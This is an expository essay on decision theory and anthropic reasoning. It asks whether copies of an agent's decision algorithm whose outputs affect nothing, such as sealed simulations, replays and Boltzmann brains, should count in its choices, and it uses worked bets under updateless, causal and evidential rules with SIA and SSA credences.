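# Copies of a decision algorithm that cannot affect the agent's actions, and whether they should count in its decisions

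## Decision algorithms, their copies, and what it means for a copy to have no effect

Decision theory studies how an agent with certain beliefs and goals should choose. Most of it assumes that the agent is in one place and chooses once, but this assumption fails for an agent whose choices come from an algorithm, because the same algorithm can run in several places on the same input. One run may move the agent's body while another runs in a predictor's computer and a third in a simulation that nobody looks at. Under several theories that date from 2009 onward, an agent chooses as though it determined the output of all these runs together. Applying such a theory requires deciding which runs to include in the calculation, and the hard cases are runs whose output has no effect.

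An *instance*, or copy, of a decision algorithm is a physical process that counts as running the algorithm on some input. People disagree about what makes a process count, and the following example deliberately includes one or two doubtful cases.

Suppose an algorithm *S* receives an input *X*, which consists of a camera image of a button on a wall and a memory of how the button works. *S* can return either *press* or *leave*. Pressing the button pays $1,000 to the owner of a particular robot, and *S*'s only goal is to increase that owner's wealth. The same computation occurs in five settings.

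- The robot. *S* runs on a computer inside a robot that stands in front of the button, and the output drives the robot's arm.
- The predictor's model. A week earlier, a predictor ran *S* on *X* on her own machine. She paid $1,000,000 into the owner's account if the output was *leave*, and nothing if it was *press*.
- The sealed simulation. Another computer runs *S* on *X* inside a casing with no cable and no screen, and wipes its memory when the run ends.
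- The replay. The day after the robot has acted, a technician plays back a recording of its internal states to check the disk for faults. The playback goes through every state that the robot went through, but a different input could not alter any of them.
- The Boltzmann brain. Somewhere very far away, particles fall by chance into an arrangement that matches *S* halfway through its work on *X*, complete with false memories of a button, and a moment later they fly apart.

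Elga (2024), in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, defines a Boltzmann brain as a randomly formed configuration that is conscious, at least briefly. On some cosmological theories that physicists take seriously, the universe is so large that fluctuations produce nearly every finite arrangement of matter again and again. If so, most of the entities with your present experiences and apparent memories are Boltzmann brains, and only a small minority are human beings.

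Only the robot's arm ever touches the button, but all five processes give the same output, barring faults. *S* returns that output in the robot, the predictor's machine and the sealed casing. The recording repeats it, and the Boltzmann brain also produces it if it holds together long enough. *X* is the same in all five settings, so *S* cannot compute from *X* which setting it is in.

### Four decision theories and Newcomb's problem

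The theories that matter here recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. In the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), she is right 99% of the time. The robot and the predictor's model form a Newcomb problem, in which pressing corresponds to taking both boxes. According to Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), fifty-seven years of debate about Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus.

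Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility conditional on its taking that action. Given one-boxing, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000. Given two-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.01 and the expected payoff is only $11,000, so the agent one-boxes.

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent considers only what its action would cause. The usual formal tool is Judea Pearl's do-operator, do(Act = *a*), which sets the action to *a*, recomputes everything causally downstream of it, and leaves all other variables unchanged. The contents of the opaque box are not downstream of the choice, so the box is equally likely to be full whichever action the agent takes, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more. The causal agent therefore two-boxes, and a good predictor will have left it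 an empty box. Neal defends two-boxing against any predictor that could exist with present technology, but makes an exception for one who simulates the chooser's thoughts, since the chooser might then be the simulation.

Yudkowsky and Soares introduced *functional decision theory* (FDT), in which an agent chooses the output of a mathematical function, its decision function, rather than a physical act. The agent asks which output would have the best results if everything that depends on the function changed accordingly. If the function returns *one-box*, the agent takes one box, and the predictor, who had an accurate model of the function, has very likely filled it. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes.

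With *V* for utility, *x* for what the agent has observed, *P* for its probabilities and *G* for a graph of what depends on what, the three rules are:

$$\mathrm{EDT:}\quad \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{Obs}=x,\ \mathrm{Act}=a)$$

$$\mathrm{CDT:}\quad \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{Act}=a),\ \mathrm{Obs}=x)$$

$$\mathrm{FDT:}\quad \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=a))$$

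In the FDT rule, the predictor's model is related to the agent by *subjunctive dependence*, which holds between two processes when their outputs agree because both compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither has ever influenced the other. A scribe in Paris writes down what her calculator shows. Her note also depends on the sum, but through ordinary causation, which they treat as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are merely correlated, and repainting hers would not change the one in Tokyo. In the button example, the sealed simulation is like the distant calculator, and the replay is like the scribe's note.

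A function can have many instances, so an FDT agent treats them all as changing together. Levinstein and Soares (2020) make this explicit in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Their standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins in separate rooms. A causal agent defects, but an FDT agent cooperates because whatever its algorithm returns, its twin's returns too. The same idea appears in the theory of learning agents. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), agents hold beliefs about whole universes that contain both their own policy and their surroundings, and such an agent has reason to cooperate once it has conclusive proof that its opponent is a perfect copy.

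FDT's rule takes the graph *G* as given. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a method for inferring from observation which things depend subjunctively on which, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Levinstein and Soares add that a full version would need an account of when two algorithms are similar enough. These gaps don't matter in Newcomb's problem, which stipulates that the predictor is reliable, but they matter a good deal for a recording or a chance arrangement of particles.

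*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) is older than FDT and similar to it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asked readers to imagine being an AI's source code *S*, which receives a string *X* of all its memories and sense data and must return a string *Y*. The physical world is represented as a program that calls *S*. Since the agent does not know which world it lives in, it considers many candidate programs. It looks for every place where they call *S* on *X*, or call another routine that always gives the same answer, and then returns the *Y* that makes the programs run in the way it most prefers. It never conditions its probabilities on *X*.

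"Updateless" refers to that last feature. Counterfactual mugging illustrates it, whereas Newcomb's problem does not, because the UDT agent one-boxes there just as the evidential agent does. In counterfactual mugging, a fair coin lands heads, and a reliable predictor asks the agent for $100. Had the coin landed tails, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000, provided she predicted that it would hand over the $100 on heads. In Dai's version the agent starts with $100. From the standpoint before the toss, paying leaves the agent with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. The updateless agent therefore pays, while an agent that has updated on heads sees only a loss of $100 and refuses.

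Dai later repaired a fault in the theory by having the agent choose a *policy*, a map from possible inputs to outputs, as a whole. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the exact form. For each policy *f* the agent computes

$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

where *E* is one joint history of all the programs, *U*(*E*) is its utility, and *M*(*f*,*E*) is the probability the agent gives to that history on the supposition that its algorithm implements *f*. It finds the best *f* once, and on receiving *X* returns *f*(*X*). An example in LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum where Dai published, shows why the repair was needed. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if a simulation of the agent that saw the other side of the coin chose differently. An agent that settles its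 answer to each input separately may take $10, if it expects its counterpart to do so. An agent that chooses a whole policy takes $20 in both cases.

FDT and UDT differ in ways that matter little here. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that also selects policies, and the remaining disagreement is mostly over whether to model dependence with causal-style graphs or with conditional probabilities. Either kind of agent needs a list of the places in the world where its function's output appears.

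### Credence about which instance one is

An agent that might be any of several instances can also hold a *self-locating credence*, a degree of belief about which one it is. Two rules dominate the literature. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, state both:

- Self-sampling assumption (SSA): reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class.
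- Self-indication assumption (SIA): given that you exist, favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do, other things equal.

Suppose a coin toss creates one observer on heads and two on tails. SIA gives each of the three possible observers a credence of one third, as LessWrong's *Self-indication assumption* explains, so tails gets two thirds. SSA, with all observers in the reference class, gives heads one half and each of the two tails observers one quarter. Both rules require a count of observers, but neither specifies whether to include a sealed simulation.

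A causal agent can also take account of its copies through self-locating credence. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that this differs from FDT because a causal agent unsure whether it is the robot or the predictor's model thinks it influences either the physical act or the prediction, but not both, whereas an FDT agent thinks it determines both.

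### Naturalized induction and bridge hypotheses

The question of how an agent would find its instances is part of a problem called *naturalized induction*. Standard formal models of learning put the reasoner outside the world it learns about, receiving data and outputting predictions. A naturalized reasoner would treat its own computations as processes in the world, like any other.

Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, uses an imaginary reasoner called Cai to explain the difficulty. Cai receives a sequence of colours, always cyan, magenta or yellow, and has to predict the next ones. It starts out believing that it is a black tile in the middle of a three-by-three cellular automaton, a grid of white, black and gray tiles that change shade over time by fixed local laws. It can sense only the four tiles that share an edge with it, so it reads its colours in groups of four,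 as reports from the south, west, north and east.

To predict colours from tiles, Cai needs laws for the tiles and a rule that links tiles to colours. Bensinger gives it two hypotheses, each with its own laws and link. Hypothesis A has a simple link, with black tiles seen as cyan, white as yellow and gray as magenta, but its laws are messy. Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white and a gray one turns black, and there are further exceptions for black tiles. Hypothesis B has a single law, that neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, but it adds an odd exception to A's link, that a gray tile to the north looks cyan. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen so far, but they differ about the tiles and about the colours Cai will see next.

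The linking part is a *bridge hypothesis*. It connects items in the agent's own format, such as an experience of cyan, to items in a physical model, such as a black tile to the south. Bensinger argues that every reasoner of this sort needs one, because its data and its model are of different types and something has to match them. He also argues that designers should not hard-code the bridge as an axiom, since they are not certain how a machine's percepts arise from physics. The agent also has to weigh the complexity of its bridges against that of its physics. With no limit on the bridges, it could believe that the universe is one apricot and that each atom of the apricot has its own elaborate link to some experience, but too strict a limit would lead it to conclude that the world is made of things shaped like its own sensations.

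Cai cannot be a single black tile, as it pictures itself, because its reasoning is far too complex to fit into a tile with three states. A physical pattern somewhere in the world runs Cai, and Cai eventually needs bridges to that pattern too if it is to predict its own behaviour. If the world contains several such patterns, the bridge is a claim about which of them, or how many of them, Cai is.

The colour example concerns perception, and most discussion of bridges has also focused on perception. But Bensinger also lists bridges that run the opposite way, from an experienced decision to a behavioural consequence or to an expected outcome of the behaviour. Other bridges identify a decision with a physical state, or assert only a correlation. For the robot, a bridge on the percept side would be "when the camera faces a button, I get *X*", and one on the action side would be "when I return *press*,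 that arm goes forward". All five processes in the example have something that corresponds to *X*, but only one has an arm.

### What coupling means

To see what one instance does, one has to change its output and nothing else. Supposing that *S* returned something else on *X* doesn't help sort the five cases, because it changes all of them together and makes the sealed simulation look as though it had moved the robot's arm. Yudkowsky and Soares use the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between type and token to say that an FDT agent intervenes on the type, while a CDT agent intervenes on the token "my action is *a*". Coupling is a property of tokens, so the test for it takes the instances one at a time.

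Let *O*<sub>1</sub>, …, *O*<sub>n</sub> be the outputs of the instances, and let *B* be what the agent's actuators do in response to *X*. Instance *i* is *coupled* if there are two outputs *y* and *y*′, and some setting *o* of all the other instances' outputs, for which

$$P(B \mid \mathrm{do}(O_i=y,\ O_{-i}=o)) \;\neq\; P(B \mid \mathrm{do}(O_i=y',\ O_{-i}=o))$$

Suppose we overwrite an instance's output after it is produced but before it goes anywhere, while holding every other instance's output fixed. If the arm behaves the same with or without the change, whatever the other outputs are, the instance is *disconnected*.

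The phrase "some setting" lets the definition cover backup systems. Suppose two computers control the arm, and the arm presses if either of them returns *press*. While one is at *press*, overwriting the other changes nothing, even though both are wired in. With the first set to *leave*, overwriting the second changes whether the arm presses. Restricting *B* to the response to *X* excludes indirect effects. If the owner spent the predictor's million on a better arm for the robot, the predictor's model would have moved the actuators indirectly, which is not the kind of control at issue.

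The test overwrites the output of one instance of a deterministic function, so that two instances give different answers to the same input. Logic forbids this when both instances run correctly, but an overwritten output is a glitch, like one a cosmic ray could cause by striking a chip, and what would follow from a glitch is an ordinary question of cause and effect. The FDT agent has a harder task, because it must imagine the function itself having a value that it does not have. One can therefore determine whether a copy is coupled without solving FDT's open problem. The test does assume that we already know which arm belongs to the agent, which in the example is the robot's.

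Saying that a copy "has no effect" can mean at least three things. The copy may have no actuator, so its output never reaches the arm. Its output may have no reader, meaning that no process outside the instance takes it as an input. Or its output may make no difference to anything the agent values. A copy without a reader also lacks an actuator, because the arm's motor would count as a reader. Otherwise, a copy can have no effect in one sense but have an effect in another. The predictor's model has no actuator, but $1,000,000 depends on its output. The replay has a reader, the technician, who would see a different last frame if someone altered it and might replace the disk, but this would not make the owner richer or poorer. A disconnected copy whose output affects nothing the agent values is *inert*.

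| Process | Moves the robot's arm? | Does anything outside read the output? | Changes the owner's wealth? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Yes | Yes, the arm's motor | Yes, by $1,000 | Coupled |
| Predictor's model | No | Yes, the predictor | Yes, by $1,000,000 | Disconnected, not inert |
| Sealed simulation | No | No | No | Inert |
| Replay | No | Yes, the technician | No | Inert |
| Boltzmann brain | No | No | No | Inert |

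The column on wealth would look different for an agent with other values. An agent that cared how its copies felt could not ignore the sealed simulation just because nobody reads its output, since the output might change what the simulation experiences next. Even then, a copy must last long enough for its decision to affect its experience. In *Boltzmann brain decision theory*, Armstrong treats a decision as irrelevant if the Boltzmann brain that makes it vanishes at once. On this account, the decision matters only if the brain survives for a second or more and its later experience is caused by what it decided.

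Subjunctive dependence concerns what a process's output depends on, while coupling concerns what depends on that output. The sealed simulation depends on the value of *S* at *X* as strictly as the robot does, but nothing downstream depends on the simulation.

### Two answers to which copies count

What an agent does can depend on which agents it counts as instances of itself. Oesterheld (2017) gives an example called One Button Per Agent in *Naturalized induction*. Two similar agents with the same utility function sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Pushing agent 1's button adds 1 unit of utility to the world, and pushing agent 2's subtracts 50. You know that agent 1 is an instance of you. If agent 2 is also an instance of you, you should not push. If it is not, a causal agent pushes, but an evidential agent still does not, provided the two agents' choices are strongly correlated.

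Oesterheld's companion case is a problem for the evidential agent too. The two agents now live in different possible worlds, only one of which is real, and you again know that the agent in world 1 is an instance of you. If the agent in world 2 does not count as you, your present experience shows that world 2 is not real, and pushing is safe. If that agent does count as you, pushing risks the loss of 50. The verdict changes even though the physical description of each world stays the same. Oesterheld doubts that there is any objective fact about whether a given physical process implements a given algorithm. If there is none, these verdicts depend on a convention.

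One answer is to count every process that computes the function. This is the natural reading of Dai's instruction to look for all the places where the world calls *S* on *X*, and of Levinstein and Soares's statement that all instances of a function vary together. One argument for it is that *S* cannot distinguish itself from its copies that have no effect. The robot and the sealed simulation go through the same steps on the same input, so any rule that counts one and excludes the other has to appeal to wiring that *S* cannot inspect. The problem with this answer concerns self-locating belief. If every copy counts equally there, and the universe is as large as some cosmologists suspect, the robot should be fairly sure that it is a passing fluctuation with no arm.

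The rival answer is to count only processes whose output has an effect. Armstrong expresses the idea behind this in terms of FDT and UDT, saying that an agent's decisions make a difference only when they change what happens. Bensinger's action-side bridges suggest a way to build this idea into an agent's beliefs, by requiring every hypothesis about the agent's location to pair the agent's decisions with some physical consequence. A hypothesis that places the agent in a sealed simulation fails this requirement, because the agent's decisions there have no such consequence.

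Which copies count then depends on what "something" covers. If it covers only the agent's own actuators, the predictor's model is excluded along with the inert copies. A robot that reasons this way presses the button and collects $1,000 for its owner, but the predictor has put no money in the account. If "something" covers anything the agent values, the predictor's model counts and the robot leaves the button alone, but then no one can tell which copies count without knowing what the agent values.

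## Why copies without effects drop out of an updateless calculation

An updateless agent can treat every process that computes its decision function as an instance, because copies without effects cancel out when it compares two policies. It therefore doesn't need to know which copies count before it decides.

Let *w* range over the worlds the agent thinks possible, and let *P*(*w*) be its prior probability for each. Write *U*<sub>w</sub>(*f*) for the utility of world *w* when every instance in it follows policy *f*. The expected utility of the policy is then

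$$EU(f)=\sum_{w}P(w)\,U_w(f)$$

Now add an inert copy to some of the worlds. Its output affects nothing the agent values, so it can contribute only whatever its presence is worth, such as the cost of the electricity it uses. Call that amount *c*<sub>w</sub>. It may be positive, negative or zero, but it is the same under every policy. The difference between policies *f* and *g* is

$$\sum_{w}P(w)\,[U_w(f)+c_w]-\sum_{w}P(w)\,[U_w(g)+c_w]=\sum_{w}P(w)\,[U_w(f)-U_w(g)]$$

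and the constants are gone. If a sealed simulation uses $3 of the robot owner's electricity, pressing the button and leaving it alone both become $3 worse. A million such simulations make both $3 million worse, and the better choice is still the better choice.

The argument has four premises:

- The agent's utility ignores what happens inside the copy. For an agent that cares how its copies feel, *c*<sub>w</sub> can vary with the policy.
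- Nobody outside responds to the copy's output, as a predictor would, or lets the policy determine how many copies to run. If a technician ran a thousand sealed simulations of every robot disposed to press, the $3,000 electricity bill would be a cost of pressing.
- The copy's presence adds to the value of everything else or subtracts from it, but does not rescale it. This fails for an agent that cares about average winnings per copy.
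- The agent chooses by its prior. An agent that first raises its probability for worlds with many copies of itself has already let the inert copies into the calculation, and subtracting constants will not remove them.

### A coin and 999 inert copies

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, there are 1,000 copies of the agent, one coupled and 999 inert. If it lands tails, there is only one copy, which is coupled. Every copy has the same evidence, including an offer to bet on the coin, but only the coupled copy's answer places the bet. The agent cares only about the total amount won.

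Bet 1 pays $1 on heads and costs $2 on tails. Accepting has an expected value of ½ × $1 − ½ × $2 = −$0.50 under the prior, so the updateless agent refuses.

An agent that holds a self-locating credence must also choose between SIA and SSA and decide how to evaluate an answer. SIA favours worlds with more observers, while SSA here leaves heads at one half and divides that half among the 1,000 copies. The agent may treat its copies' choices as *linked*, supposing that they all answer as it does, as an evidential or functional agent would. Or it may evaluate *causally* and consider only the effects of this one instance's answer.

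With SIA, the agent gives heads a credence of 1000/1001. If it also treats the copies' choices as linked, it reasons that on heads all the copies will accept, so the coupled copy will win the dollar. Accepting then seems to be worth 1000/1001 × 1 − 1/1001 × 2, or about +0.997 dollars, so the agent accepts a bet that loses 50 cents on average.

A causal agent with SIA avoids the mistake. It has credence 1/1001 that it is the coupled copy after heads, 1/1001 that it is the coupled copy after tails, and 999/1001 that its answer has no effect. Accepting has an expected value of (1 − 2)/1001 = −1/1001, so the agent refuses.

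Bet 2 pays $10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. The updateless agent uses the prior to value the bet at $4.50, so it accepts. A causal agent with SSA assigns credence 1/2000 to the coin landing heads and its being the coupled copy, and 1/2 to the coin landing tails and its being the coupled copy. It therefore values the bet at 10/2000 − 1/2 = −0.495 dollars and declines. An agent that uses SSA but treats its copies' choices as linked values the bet at $4.50, as the updateless agent does.

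In general, suppose a bet pays *a* on heads and *b* on tails, and there are *N* inert copies after heads.

| Method | Value of accepting | Bet 1 | Bet 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless | (*a* + *b*)/2 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| SSA, linked | (*a* + *b*)/2 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| SIA, causal | (*a* + *b*)/(*N* + 2) | −0.001 | 0.009 |
| SIA, linked | ((*N* + 1)*a* + *b*)/(*N* + 2) | 0.997 | 9.989 |
| SSA, causal | *a*/(2(*N* + 1)) + *b*/2 | −0.9995 | −0.495 |

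SIA multiplies the odds of heads by *N* + 1. Causal evaluation divides them by the same factor, because only one in *N* + 1 of the copies after heads can affect anything. An agent that uses both, or neither, ranks the options as the updateless agent does, but an agent that uses only one is off by a factor of 1,000. With SIA and linked choices, it would risk almost $1,000 on tails to win $1 on heads. With SSA and causal evaluation, it would demand more than $1,000 on heads for every dollar it risked on tails.

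Inert copies mislead an agent only when they are unevenly spread over the possible worlds, which shifts the weight of one world relative to another, and the agent's method of evaluating choices does not undo that shift. Their total number does not matter. If tails also came with 999 inert copies, all five methods would give the same answer on every bet.

### Which credences go with which decision rules

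The pairing also holds beyond this coin example. SIA gives every instance in a world a credence proportional to that world's prior, so the ratio of any two coupled copies' credences equals the ratio of their worlds' priors, however many inert copies those worlds contain. The inert copies also receive credence, but a causal agent multiplies it by zero. Under SSA, if the reference class contains only copies with the agent's own evidence, the agent only rules out the worlds that have no such copy. Linked evaluation then counts everything the policy does in each remaining world.

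*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2017) observes that an evidential agent with SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal agent with SIA, so we cannot infer an agent's credences or its decision theory from its behaviour alone. Much of the formal work uses the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday. If a fair coin landed tails, a drug then wipes her memory of Monday and she wakes again on Tuesday. On waking, "thirders" give heads a credence of one third, as SIA requires, and "halfers" give it one half. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2017) proved that a causal thirder always maximises her expected payout, as judged in advance, if the game is additive, meaning that the total payout is the sum of her winnings at each awakening. A causal halfer sometimes fails to do so. Conitzer does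 not think this settles which credence is right.

Outside additive games, the causal pairing gives a weaker guarantee. Piccione and Rubinstein showed in 1997 that if a causal thirder expects to follow a policy that is best in advance at every other decision point, she has no reason to depart from it at this one. The same can also be true of worse policies, so she may settle on one of those instead. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies both pairings as kinds of equilibrium, and a policy that is best in advance is an equilibrium under either. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, but an agent can use gradient methods to search for causal equilibria, so one with limited computing power may have to accept a causal equilibrium.

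Cooper and colleagues asked how far the causal pairing extends to agents whose surroundings depend on their policy without containing literal copies of them. In their main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora play a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora chooses twice, with her memory wiped in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

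$$F(p)=\tfrac{1}{6}+2p^2-\tfrac{4}{3}p^3$$

This is exactly what would happen if Theodora, each time she woke, ran three simulations of Dorothea, did what the majority did with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore think that she may be the real Dorothea or one of six simulations, and under SIA she assigns each of these seven possibilities a credence of 1/7. As a causal agent, she can then settle on *p* ≈ 0.88, the best policy in advance, but also on never cooperating, or on *p* ≈ 0.36, the worst policy of all.

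In the same model, four simulations can produce any dependence that three can, if Theodora ignores one of them, making it inert. Dorothea's credence that she is herself then falls from 1/7 to 1/9, and she now thinks she might be a simulation that nobody consults. But six of the eight simulations still have an effect, so the odds that she is one of those rather than herself stay at six to one. Cooper and colleagues prove that the same policies are open to the causal agent whichever number of simulations she assumes.

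Their answer to the larger question is a qualified yes. A simulation model of this kind exists exactly when the dependence is a polynomial with non-negative coefficients. If the dependence is only continuous, a series of such models can approximate it. If it is discontinuous, then in some problems no reasonable theory of self-locating belief always makes the best policy acceptable to a causal agent.

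Pairing SSA with linked choices also works only if the copies whose choices are linked are the same copies that share the agent's evidence. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) uses a case where these two groups differ to construct a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Evidential agents accept these bets whether they are halfers or thirders.

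The coin example breaks down in a similar way if every copy sees a random number between one and a million on its wall. Suppose yours is 417. It is about a thousand times more likely that some copy sees 417 after heads than after tails, because there are more copies after heads. Even an agent that only rules out worlds in which nobody sees 417 therefore gives heads a credence of about 0.999. The number is irrelevant to the bet, so the agent expects its copies to answer alike whatever numbers they see, and it accepts Bet 1 at an apparent value of 0.997. The updateless agent chooses one policy for all the numbers and still calculates the value of accepting as −0.5.

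The mismatch can also go the other way, as Anthony DiGiovanni shows in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). Ten people close their eyes. If a fair coin lands heads, one of them at random gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in red may take a bet that pays $2 on heads and costs $1 on tails. A person in red who does not update on her jacket's color, and who doubts that the others will choose as she does, values the bet at +$0.50. Before the jackets are handed out, a policy of taking the bet in red is worth ½ × 1/10 × $2 − ½ × $1, which is −$0.40 per person.

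### Anthropics as a question about values

Dai originally became interested in updateless decision theory through puzzles about observers, and his *Torture vs. Dust vs. the Presumptuous Philosopher* (2009) applies the theory to a puzzle from Nick Bostrom. Physicists have two candidate theories of everything that seem equally plausible. Under *T*1 the universe holds a trillion trillion observers, and under *T*2 it holds a trillion times as many. The physicists plan a simple experiment to decide between the theories. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because *T*2 is already a trillion times more likely.

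Dai turns this into a decision about whether to run an experiment that costs one dollar. If people skip it and assume *T*2 when *T*1 is true, they build a power plant that blows up and kills someone. An updateless agent keeps the probability of each theory at one half. But its algorithm runs about a trillion times as often in the *T*2 worlds, so a policy of skipping the experiment saves about a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills. Whether that is a good trade is a moral question. Dai concludes more generally that updateless decision theory "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". One could then adjust one's morality to fit one's views about evidence, or adjust those views to fit one's morality, and Dai reports wavering between the two.

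The factor of a trillion comes from the dollars saved, and the number of times the algorithm runs matters only because each run saves a dollar. Suppose that all but a trillion trillion of the observers in *T*2 were sealed simulations, with no dollars to save and no experiment to skip. The algorithm would run just as often as before, and a believer in SIA would be just as sure of *T*2. But skipping the experiment would save a dollar each for about as many people under *T*2 as it would kill under *T*1, and hardly anyone would think that worthwhile.

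Armstrong developed this approach into *anthropic decision theory*, which does not use self-locating credences. He defines a *linking* as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents can make, for instance that they will decide alike. A linking is *self-confirming* if believing it leads both agents to make it true. An agent that follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility using the probabilities an outside observer would give to the worlds. Armstrong regards the theory as the anthropic version of updateless and functional decision theory.

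He tests it by offering Beauty, each time she wakes, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The most she should pay for it can be calculated without using her credences. If all her winnings go to a single cause she is devoted to, a price of *x* gives the cause ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x*, so she should buy at any price below two thirds of a pound, as one would expect of a thirder. If she cares instead about the average winnings of her awakened selves, the tails term counts once rather than twice and her limit is half a pound, as for a halfer.

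If Beauty's purchase on Tuesday is void, her awakening that day has no effect. The Beauty with a cause then gains 1 − *x* only once on tails, so the most she will pay drops from two thirds to one half. She still wakes twice on tails, so SIA would still give tails a probability of two thirds.

The averaging Beauty shows why the cancellation argument needs its premise about rescaling. Her void purchase earns nothing, but she still includes Tuesday's self in her average. Tails therefore yields an average of (1 − *x*)/2, and her limit falls to one third of a pound. Armstrong makes the related point that an averaging agent's limit moves closer to two thirds the more it cares about bystanders who take no part in the bet. In the coin example, an agent that averaged over all its copies would value Bet 2 at ½ × 10/1000 − ½ × 1 = −0.495 and would be right to refuse it. A causal agent using SSA reaches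 the same figure, so its refusal is a mistake only if it cares about the total.

Armstrong also points out that SIA fails when the expected number of observers is infinite. Inert copies alone can cause this. Suppose the agent considers an endless list of worlds, where the *n*th world has prior 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> and contains one coupled copy and 3<sup>*n*</sup> inert ones. The expected number of copies is then infinite, so SIA assigns no credences. If the agent's utilities are bounded and the inert copies have no value to it, the updateless sum is still finite, and the agent ranks policies as it would without the inert copies.

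### The billion rooms

In *Forcing Anthropics* (2009), Yudkowsky presents a case that seems to make counting copies unavoidable. Someone looks up a binary digit of pi that you do not know. If it is 1, he creates a billion copies of you in green rooms and one in a red room. If it is 0, he creates one in a green room and a billion in red rooms. You wake up in a red room. Yudkowsky thinks only two answers might be coherent. Either the digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, or the odds are a billion to one in favour of 0.

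Suppose you answer 50% because a copy in a red room exists either way. Yudkowsky asks why you don't then believe you are a Boltzmann brain. A universe of random fluctuations is a simple hypothesis, and it also guarantees that someone has your present experiences. The usual objection is that the vast majority of randomly formed brains would experience something like television static, so an orderly experience like yours would be very surprising. But this objection relies on counting copies, as does the reasoning you rejected by answering 50%. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not do without such counting, though he also announced that he would argue for 50% the next day.

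The cancellation argument removes the difficulty for decision-making. Suppose the agent gives the random universe a prior of 0.999999, and every copy there dissolves before its output affects anything. All policies then do equally well in that universe, so their ranking depends only on the orderly universes, which hold the remaining millionth of the prior. The agent therefore plans for an orderly world without having to conclude that it lives in one. Yudkowsky also wanted a reason to expect that the next moment will not be chaos, which a ranking of policies does not provide.

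Bets in the red room work the same way. A reader of *Forcing Anthropics* replied with an example in which each copy has $1,000 and those in red rooms may stake it all to get back $1,001 if the digit is 0. If they all accept, average wealth per copy rises by almost a dollar when the digit is 0 and falls by a millionth of a dollar when it is 1. An agent that cares about all its copies should accept, and can see this without deciding on a posterior. But if all but one of the copies in red rooms are inert when the digit is 0, accepting wins only $1 in that case and loses $1,000 when the digit is 1, so the agent should refuse. With SIA and linked choices it would still accept, as it did with Bet 1.

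### Whether to choose by the prior

The premise about choosing by the prior has met the most resistance of the four. The usual argument for it is that an agent who breaks it can lose money for certain. For example, before the coin toss, a bookmaker offers the agent with SIA and linked choices a bet that loses $1.50 on heads and wins $1.60 on tails. The agent has no copies to count yet, so it values the bet at 5 cents on average and accepts. After the toss, the bookmaker offers Bet 1 to all the copies, and they accept that too. The agent loses $0.50 on heads (−1.50 + 1) and $0.40 on tails (1.60 − 2).

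Briggs published a Dutch book of this form against Beauty in 2010. Critics of the combination say it double counts, because Beauty counts the Tuesday awakening once when she raises her credence in tails and again when she doubles her winnings there. The agent in the coin example counts the inert copies only in its credence, since they never enter the winnings, but it shouldn't count them even there.

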